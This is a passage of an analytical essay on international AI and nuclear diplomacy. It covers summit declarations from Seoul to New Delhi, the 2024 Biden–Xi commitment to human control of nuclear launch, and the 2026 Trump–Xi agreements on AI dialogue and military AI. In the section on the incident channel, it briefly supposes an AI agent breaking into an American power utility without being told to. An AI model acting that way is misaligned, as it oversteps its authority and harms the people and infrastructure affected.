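Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese representatives took part in the discussions, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreement. Neither gave a reason. China may have objected to the content or to the role of a group of institutes it didn't belong to, or it may have had no chance to shape the text.

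### Two refusals in Paris

France renamed the next meeting from a safety summit to an "action" summit, invited more than a thousand people and used it to attract investment. A few days before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the joint statement. It reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's safety institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes".

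The final version, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, is almost identical. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in cooperation on safety, but did not repeat the warning from Bletchley or mention the thresholds promised in Seoul. The only danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on "information integrity". Of the 27 countries that had aimed to propose thresholds before the Paris summit, 21 signed a statement there that contained none. Campaigners complained, but no government seems to have suffered noticeable consequences.

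In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the summit a missed opportunity but welcomed its move away from talk of existential threats.

China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also warned countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers, comparing this to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW.

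Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough to address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word to a member of the House of Lords.

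The two governments gave different official reasons for refusing to sign. Observers could learn little from either refusal about what the government thought of catastrophic risk, because the statement didn't mention it. A government could have refused because it took the danger very seriously. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on such risks, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Vance's speech was far more informative, since he argued openly for putting growth ahead of safety.

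The refusals showed that the United States might no longer sign even a mild text at a friendly summit. They also raised doubts about Britain's independence. Downing Street insisted that "This isn't about the US", but it would have said the same if it had been following Washington, so the denial was weak evidence. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed Britain's refusal partly because it would help British companies work with American partners.

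Britain may still have had sincere reasons. Days after the summit, it renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its complaint that the Paris text neglected national security, but also fits a wish to please the Trump administration. Britain gave its reasons publicly, which it had not done with its objections to the nuclear sentence in 2021, but many people still looked for other motives.

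Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Canadian list of Paris signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Press coverage concentrated on the first two, presumably because people had expected them to sign.

### New Delhi

The United States and Britain both went back to endorsing the joint declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out a day late, on a Saturday night. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations as endorsers at that point. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. It includes China and Russia,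 as well as the United States, Israel and Iran, despite that month's attack on Iran.

The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "risk", "safety" or "control". The endorsers came closest to acknowledging a danger when they noted that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects". Most of the text is about spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, training and scientific cooperation. These are reasonable aims, especially for poorer countries, but endorsing them did not show whether a government feared AI.

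The omission was already in a revised draft that diplomats were circulating on 10 February, so it wasn't a last-minute concession to win over the Americans. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains that draft, which is almost word for word the same as the final text. Earlier drafts may have differed. India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, where the language on catastrophic harm had already disappeared.

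### Did more signatories mean vaguer words?

Critics attacked even the Bletchley text as empty. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by Australia's Lowy Institute, called it "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". An obvious explanation is that the drafters had to satisfy every government. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a precise commitment, the chance that all would accept it would be about 90% for two governments, 23% for the 29 parties at Bletchley and 1% for the 92 endorsers in New Delhi. A host who wants every signature will therefore leave such commitments out.

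But governments don't decide independently, and the number of parties doesn't reliably predict what a declaration says. The Seoul ministerial statement had 28 parties, only one fewer than the Bletchley Declaration, and was more precise about loss of control. The Seoul leaders' declaration had eleven parties and didn't mention it. The drafters and the host's aims seem to have mattered more than the number of parties, with Sunak wanting a warning and Macron wanting investment.

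China's presence may have mattered too. In the years after Bletchley, only one of these texts described AI evading human oversight, and China didn't sign it. This is weak evidence that Beijing resisted such language. Fortune reported that several Chinese academics who attended Bletchley had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity", so the worry had respectable supporters in China. The United States has also been an obstacle since early 2025.

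Defenders of the Bletchley Declaration can reply that a precise text without China would have failed its purpose. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and each has reason to fear that the other will ignore the dangers to win. Before November 2023, American officials who wanted to discuss catastrophic AI risk with Beijing had no joint text to cite. Afterwards they could cite one that China had endorsed, and Chinese officials could do the same with Washington. That may have made later talks between the two governments a little easier to propose, though this is hard to show.

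China's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration carries some information because China doesn't sign every summit text. It didn't sign in Seoul. Its endorsement in New Delhi is much less informative. China and the United States again endorsed the same text there, but it contained nothing that either needed to hear from the other. Accepting vague language at Bletchley was probably worth it to get so many countries to sign, because the declaration kept its sentence about catastrophic harm. Without that sentence, China's signature would have confirmed little.

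### Bletchley and the 1985 sentence

The 1985 sentence has 11 words and is easy to repeat after one hearing, while the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm has 22 and sits in the middle of a long paragraph. The difference is partly bad luck in drafting, but the two sentences also make different kinds of claim.

Reagan and Gorbachev said that a nuclear war "cannot be won", which holds however likely such a war is. They could rely on Hiroshima and four decades of weapons tests as evidence of what the bombs would do. The governments at Bletchley were describing systems that mostly didn't exist yet, and they admitted that they couldn't predict them. "Potential" was probably the strongest word that so many governments could have agreed on, given the evidence in 2023.

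The 1985 sentence also contains a rule, which critics can use to argue against a particular weapon. Someone who quotes the Bletchley Declaration to a government can only ask whether it takes the risk seriously, and the government can reply that it has set up an institute. No particular AI model, however dangerous, would contradict the declaration. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul might have supplied a rule, since a company that released a model beyond an agreed threshold would have visibly broken it.

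Leaders have repeated the 1985 sentence several times. At the later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, governments praised Bletchley's work, built on it or ignored it, but they never repeated its sentence on catastrophic harm. A sentence on AI that leaders could repeat would probably have to name one thing that nobody should do. Biden and Xi tried this in November 2024, with a commitment that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

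## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons two years before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did. In January 2021 a commission advising the American government had recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The commission also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect a crisis.

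Britain acted first, promising in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The next month France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the leader's order to the warnings and advice the leader receives. In October the Biden administration made the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review and extended it to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

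The three governments presented their promise as a way to carry out the five-power statement of January 2022. But they made it in a paper that also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so neither Russia nor China was likely to join them.

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to work together on AI risks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but made no commitment about nuclear weapons. Their officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments published separate accounts, and China used its account partly to complain about American restrictions on technology. Cooperation was easier at the United Nations, where each government co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI that year.

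Beijing had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on military AI and adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". It repeated, almost unchanged, the three powers' 2022 wording on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China attended but did not sign, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

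Two months later, on 16 November, Xi accepted a shorter commitment when he met Biden in Lima during an Asia-Pacific summit. When a reporter asked whether China had changed its position since Seoul, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said he couldn't speak for Beijing but added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

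China may not have needed to change its position much. In Lima it accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not of everything that informs or carries out that decision. Xi could also settle the wording with Biden as an equal, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of dozens of signatories to a text based on Western language. Neither government has confirmed either explanation.

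### Two accounts of one sentence

Biden and Xi issued no joint text in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

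The Chinese-language account also includes the commitment. The Xinhua journalists Han and Yang put it at the end of a long sentence about AI: *ying weichi you renlei kongzhi he wuqi shiyong de jueding*, or roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". The grammar also allows a slightly different reading, that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of the weapons, but both readings leave the choice to people.

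Both governments' English accounts placed the sentence on human control in a passage about AI, but the sentence did not mention AI. China's state news agency made the connection explicit in an English item that referred to human control "instead of AI" (Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024)).

These were parallel readouts, and on other subjects they differed in the usual way.

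| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry's first account |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Both leaders "affirmed the need" for human control | Both leaders "stressed the need" for human control |
| Military AI | Both leaders wanted prudent and responsible development | Nothing |
| Taiwan | Biden opposed unilateral changes by either side and criticised Chinese military activity | Biden did not support "Taiwan independence" |
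| A new Cold War | Nothing | Xi said it "should not be fought and cannot be won" |

The two rows on Taiwan and the Cold War don't show what the leaders agreed on, if anything. Xi's remark about a new Cold War borrows the form of the 1985 sentence, but only the Chinese published it, so nobody can quote it as Biden's view. On nuclear weapons, each government reported a commitment by both presidents in nearly identical words. This made it common knowledge that Washington and Beijing each attributed the commitment to both men, which is most of what a joint text would have achieved.

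A single text agreed by both governments would have prevented the brief confusion over the military AI sentence. The first Chinese account omitted the sentence, and readers had to guess whether Beijing had rejected it or thought it unimportant. About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It listed both the nuclear commitment and a sentence on prudent military AI among the meeting's "common understandings", this time in words very close to Washington's.

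A readout is also easier for a successor to ignore, because it belongs to the administration that wrote it. Biden's is now on an archived website, under a notice describing it as historical material "frozen in time". Its verb is weaker than those in earlier statements. Sullivan told reporters that the White House would describe the commitment as an agreement, but the readout used the phrase "affirmed the need" for human control. The American text of the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement used "have agreed", and the three Western powers wrote in 2022 that they "will maintain" human control.

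### What the sentence leaves open

Militaries commonly distinguish three degrees of human involvement. A person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack without that person's authorisation, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but the person can intervene to stop it. In a fully automated system, nobody authorises the attack or can intervene to stop it. Biden and Xi clearly ruled out full automation of a nuclear launch. They probably also meant to rule out on-the-loop systems, but they didn't use these terms, and someone could stretch "human control" to include a person who can only veto a launch.

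Biden and Xi didn't restrict the use of AI before the decision. An AI system could analyse satellite data for signs of an attack, or choose which targets and options a leader sees. If it showed a president three possible responses and all of them were nuclear, the president would still make the decision. AI could also speed up the fighting and leave a leader less time to think. France, Britain and the United States addressed this in their 2022 paper by promising procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis, but the Lima sentence contains no such promise.

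The statement also leaves a gap around delegation. A leader could authorise submarine commanders in advance to fire if they lost contact with the capital. A human would still make the decision, but not the leader. A leader could even switch on a system that retaliates automatically when its sensors detect nuclear explosions, and argue that a human had made the decision in advance. Most people would consider that a breach of the Lima commitment, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

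The hardest case is a catastrophe that happens even though everyone respects the statement. In an invented example, an AI early-warning system operates during a long crisis in which the chance of a real attack on any one day is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Over a million such days, there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have only about a 9% chance of signaling a real attack (99 / 1,099).

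A president could keep human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi affirmed, and still order retaliation against an attack that isn't happening. In this scenario, the president has eight minutes to decide, and the screen reads "attack confirmed". The officers in the room have seen the system perform almost perfectly in exercises, which simulated attacks so often that most alarms were correct, and nobody mentions the 9% figure.

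A separate check could have prevented this. If radar operators using equally good equipment, with errors unrelated to the system's, had seen nothing, the chance of a real attack would have fallen to about 0.1%. But there may be no time to ask them. The AI system may also have already used the radar data, in which case the operators' screens could show the same error.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false, partly because it showed so few missiles. Human control protected people in this case because he distrusted the system. He would have been less useful as a check if he had been trained to defer to it, or if it had produced a fluent explanation for its report.

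The broader Western wording comes closer to addressing the problem. If people must control whatever is critical to "informing" the decision, someone should examine the warning before it reaches the president. But a person who glances at the same screen and approves the warning may satisfy the rule without reducing the danger.

### If nobody planned to automate

Critics can fairly say that Biden and Xi renounced something neither wanted. Sullivan conceded as much when he told reporters that he saw no "imminent risk" of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. U.S. policy already required human control, and few leaders would give a machine the power to start a nuclear war without them.

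But neither government could see the other's plans. In 2024 China had far fewer warheads than the United States and some reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack, so American planners could imagine Beijing automating its retaliation to guarantee it. Chinese planners, watching the Pentagon adopt AI quickly, could have had similar suspicions. Higher-order beliefs made this worse. Even if Beijing trusted Washington not to automate its launches, it might have feared that Washington suspected China of doing so and would therefore try to disable Chinese command systems early in a crisis.

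Both governments could have falsely denied such plans, which raises Aumann's objection that a rival may learn nothing from a promise. The objection is weaker here than in an arms race, because an automatic system deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. A government that built one for deterrence would want to advertise it and would lose much of the benefit by signing a denial. The Lima sentence is fairly good evidence that neither side was relying on an automatic system for deterrence. It is much weaker evidence that neither wanted automation only to save time, because a government with that aim would have every reason to keep quiet.

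No one can verify the commitment. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check whether an officer or a computer gives the final order, they would have to see software and procedures that no nuclear power would show to a rival. A government could also change these soon after an inspection. Sullivan proposed no method of verification and spoke only of starting with "basic principles".

China's agreement is stronger evidence of its intentions than the wording alone suggests, because China had been selective. It had never made such a statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and it had turned down the Seoul text only weeks earlier. Sullivan called the commitment "the start of something that we hope can be carried forward". He thought the long-term danger was that two powers with nuclear weapons and advanced AI would fail to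 agree on anything in either field.

Biden, however, had only two months left in office. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the commitment, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." Because a departing president loses little by breaking his word, the audience cost on the American side was close to zero. Biden also had little power to keep the commitment, so its value to Beijing depended on whether American policy would outlast his presidency.

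The statement was probably worth making, though the gain was small. It addressed a suspicion that was probably mild, and it did nothing about mistaken warnings, which seem more likely to lead to disaster than a leader deliberately handing the launch decision to AI.

### Laws and national promises after Lima

The American policy outlasted Biden's presidency. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In its May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, Trump's administration went further than the Lima wording by promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them.

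China restated its own position in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. It called for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". This wording covers more weapons than the Lima sentence but is vaguer about what people must do.

Russia has made no such statement with Washington. In comments to the United Nations on military AI, it described human control as an important constraint and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. In its 2026 report to the treaty's members, Russia said that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders, though a decisive role isn't necessarily an exclusive one.

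The commitments therefore differ most in how much of the process they cover.

| Commitment | Warnings and advice | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| American defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Not mentioned | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
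| India, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | A "decisive" human role | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pakistan has also endorsed the Seoul blueprint and urged every nuclear-weapon state to accept human control. Thus all but two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have supported the principle in some form. But as of July 2026 they had not agreed on definitions, and the major powers were not discussing how to implement the principle, according to the Arms Control Association.

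### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quoted the Lima commitment and urged other governments to make similar declarations. Two parallel readouts had given other countries a phrase to cite, much as a joint text would have.

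The Assembly asked for more than Biden and Xi had affirmed. It demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It cited several dangers that the Lima sentence leaves open, such as false outputs, excessive trust in automation and shorter response times.

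The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the opponents, must have abstained. The Assembly had quoted China, the United States, Britain and France, but none of the four supported the resolution.

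Britain, France and the United States had already made a promise almost as broad as the one the Assembly demanded, so their opposition to the resolution doesn't show that they want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to the word "demands", or to countries without nuclear weapons setting rules for those that have them. The United States said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, so its attitude to UN involvement had changed more than its nuclear policy.

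The nuclear powers' promises of human control have so far lasted better as national statements than as joint ones. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in spring 2026, negotiators dropped a passage on human control from the last draft, although all five nuclear-weapon states had separately endorsed the idea. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI that autumn. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

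## Washington and Shenzhen, September to November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026 and reached an agreement about AI each time, but never published a joint text about it. In September their governments separately announced a dialogue on AI. In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described on television what the two leaders had agreed about AI in war. In Shenzhen the two leaders and Vladimir Putin put their names to a joint text, but it concerned nuclear war, fuel, the United Nations and international courts.

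### One dialogue, two names

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the Sunday before, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He kept American controls on chip exports out of the proposal. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

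The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing followed on 26 September with a list of eight points, which the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) published in Chinese and the State Council issued in English. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the State Council one after the other.

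| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI incidents" |
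| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The passages on AI are so alike that officials had probably agreed on a draft and let each government choose the noun. As in Lima in 2024, anyone could check that both governments reported the same commitment. Their accounts differed more on Iran. Washington had insisted on similar wording about Iran at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring. In its version, Beijing asks only that Iran keep a promise it has already made.

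Trump calls AI "super intelligence" and wants every American government document to do the same because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing didn't adopt the term, even in English. A month after the visit, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi was still talking about "AI" in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

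Perhaps Xi agreed only that the Americans could call the technology what they liked, or made a polite remark that they took for consent. The difference hardly matters in practice, since both governments know they mean the same technology. It matters more as a test of whether White House accounts are reliable, because outsiders could compare what the White House said Xi had accepted with Beijing's own words, and the two didn't match. That is a reason for caution when American officials describe what Xi has agreed to in private.

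### A channel for undefined incidents

Neither announcement defined "incident". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American power utility without being told to. If the governments had agreed to report such break-ins within a day, silence from Beijing would suggest that it either didn't know about the break-in or had ordered it. Without that agreement, Washington could infer almost nothing from silence, because Beijing might not consider the break-in an incident. American officials would then have to guess whether they were under attack, which is the problem the channel is supposed to solve.

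The governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Wang Yi hoped that it would lead to "globally applicable rules and standards". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nixon and Brezhnev's principles concealed the two sides' disagreements in 1972, but these disagreements are public, so neither government has much reason to be surprised by them later.

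It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. China's state radio (2026) explained that both governments called it the "next" one because their officials had already discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi's visit. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

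On 10 November Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September the South Korean news agency Yonhap wrote that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting. If so, Trump and Xi kept the promise by discussing AI in Shenzhen, but if the governments had meant a separate meeting of specialists, they may have missed their first deadline.

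Days before the summit, the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a declaration on AI. Asked whether this would affect the leaders' meeting, Mao said that countries should not form "closed and exclusive small circles" around the technology, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

During the September visit, the two armed forces also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This promise attracted less attention than the AI channel but could be more useful, because an AI failure would be most dangerous if one side's forces mistook it for an attack.

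### What Bessent said about AI in war

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on limits to military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his remarks. He described the agreement in three ways that differ slightly in meaning.

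| Version | What it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep "control" |
| Bessent's first | "any military decisions that SI makes" | Always be "involved" |
| Bessent's second | "major military actions" | Not let AI be "autonomous" |
| Bessent's third | Launching a "major military operation" | Be "involved" |

All three versions cover far more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear launch, including the parts of war where armies are most likely to use AI. The first is the broadest. Read literally, it would require a person to take part whenever a missile-defence system selected an incoming rocket to shoot at, and neither military is likely to have accepted that. The other two depend on the word "major", which Bessent didn't define. An invasion is obviously major, but officers could disagree about a blockade, a cyberattack on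 a port or the sinking of one ship.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control". A commander who sends out five hundred armed drones and lets software choose their targets has been involved in launching the operation. So has one who switches on an automatic defence system and leaves it unattended. The 2024 commitment therefore remains the stricter one for nuclear weapons, even though a nuclear strike is a major military action.

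Reuters attributed the agreement to Bessent and cited no joint text or Chinese account. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. Bessent's claim is plausible because Xi had told Trump in September that people must keep control of AI, according to the Chinese service of the Russian agency Sputnik (2026). But that general remark is much less specific than a rule for armed forces.

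The interview made Bessent's account public but did not commit Xi to it. A Chinese officer who wants to know what Xi has ruled out can't safely rely on an American Treasury secretary, and an American planner can't quote Bessent to Beijing as evidence of China's position. If Beijing doesn't contradict him, that would reveal little, because it might agree with him or might not want to spoil a successful summit by arguing over his wording. In Lima, each government had at least attributed the same sentence to both presidents.

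Any audience cost falls mostly on the American side. Bessent told Americans what their president had accepted, so critics could quote Bessent if the Pentagon later let AI run a major operation on its own, while Xi could say he had never promised any such thing.

A spoken understanding can still work, as the Kennedys' promise about the missiles in Turkey did, but that promise was easy to check. Nobody outside the Chinese or American armed forces can easily see how much of an operation a person controls. The understanding also has to hold after the leaders who reached it leave office, and a later administration's record of it would be a television interview and perhaps classified notes. The AI talks that the two governments began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the American presidency changed hands, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

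Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the leaders met, Washington had also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Neither his remark nor the restrictions contradict a promise to keep people involved in military decisions, but a Chinese general assessing American intentions would have noticed both.

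### Four points from three presidents

Trump, Xi and Putin held their own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on a short joint text, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It has four numbered points:

1. The three countries, as permanent members of the UN Security Council, committed to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges.
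2. They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
3. The leaders called state consent and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance". They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction".
4. They reaffirmed the 1985 sentence and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

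The text names all three presidents, but its publication was less orderly than that of the five-power statement in 2022. Reuters at first attributed the announcement to two of the governments, under the headline *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). A later Reuters version, carried by The Korea Times as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), described a joint declaration released by all three powers. It is uncertain whether the White House published the text itself. If it did not, that would matter most to American officials, who might reasonably give less weight to a commitment they had to read on a Chinese news site.

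Britain and France, which had signed the sentence with China, Russia and the United States in 2022, were missing. All five are permanent members of the Security Council, so three of them promised to reform the United Nations without the other two. Leaving out Britain and France made some sense for the nuclear dialogue, because the other three have the largest arsenals and the most to fear from one another. The three leaders also repeated the sentence without the 2022 clause on deterring aggression, which had probably helped to persuade Britain and France.

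They also left out most of the text that had accompanied the sentence in earlier statements. The Shenzhen declaration contains no pledge to avoid war among the signatories, no promise about targeting or military superiority, and no reference to the treaty duty to negotiate disarmament. It doesn't mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran, in which two of the signatories had been fighting.

Trump changed policy by signing the sentence, since his first administration had refused to let its officials repeat it. A president who had never objected to the sentence would have revealed less by signing it. But refusing had become harder since Biden accepted the sentence for the United States, and Trump's own diplomats had been willing to accept it at the treaty conference in the spring. Trump may have changed his mind about nuclear war, or he may just have found the sentence an easy way to get a declaration.

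The dialogue could be the more valuable promise. Trump has wanted three-way nuclear talks since his first term, and China has always refused to negotiate reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. Discussing risks doesn't require China to give up any weapons, so Xi could agree to it without abandoning his position. The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Wang Yi said only that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

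### Reactions to the declaration

At a news conference afterwards, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with it. He may have wanted to reassure other countries that the three weren't giving them orders. His description was accurate, and it also fits the 1985 statement, but Gorbachev and Reagan didn't say so on the day. By saying it in public, Putin made it common knowledge that at least one signatory regarded the commitments as optional.

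Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation "positive" but added, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy." His complaint is fair, since New START had expired nine months earlier without a replacement. Trump said at the start of the meeting that nuclear weapons were not easy to give up, and later rated the summit 12 on a scale of zero to ten.

American politicians and allies mostly objected to Trump's association with Xi and Putin. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal of the United States for a photo opportunity. Reuters reported that the trip raised new questions among allies about Trump's closeness to the two leaders, and European governments held their own meeting in Berlin the same day. The Republicans had lost control of Congress that month, and some analysts thought Trump had gone to Shenzhen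 to improve his standing.

Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, was most struck by the passage on courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for Putin and other Russian officials over alleged crimes in Ukraine, which Moscow denies.

### Does the rest of the text weaken the sentence?

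Each of the other points had an obvious beneficiary. The clause on courts helped Putin. The clause on fuel suited Trump, who had urged Xi in September, when energy prices were high, to produce more refined petroleum. A leader who wanted one of these clauses had a reason to sign the whole declaration, whatever he thought about nuclear war.

This makes his signature less informative, as some invented figures show. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a government means the nuclear sentence. A government that means it would sign 95% of the time, whatever else the text contained. One that doesn't would sign the sentence alone 60% of the time, but 95% of the time if the text also gave it something it wanted. Signing the sentence alone would raise the observer's confidence to about 86% (0.76 / 0.88), while signing the package would leave it at 80%.

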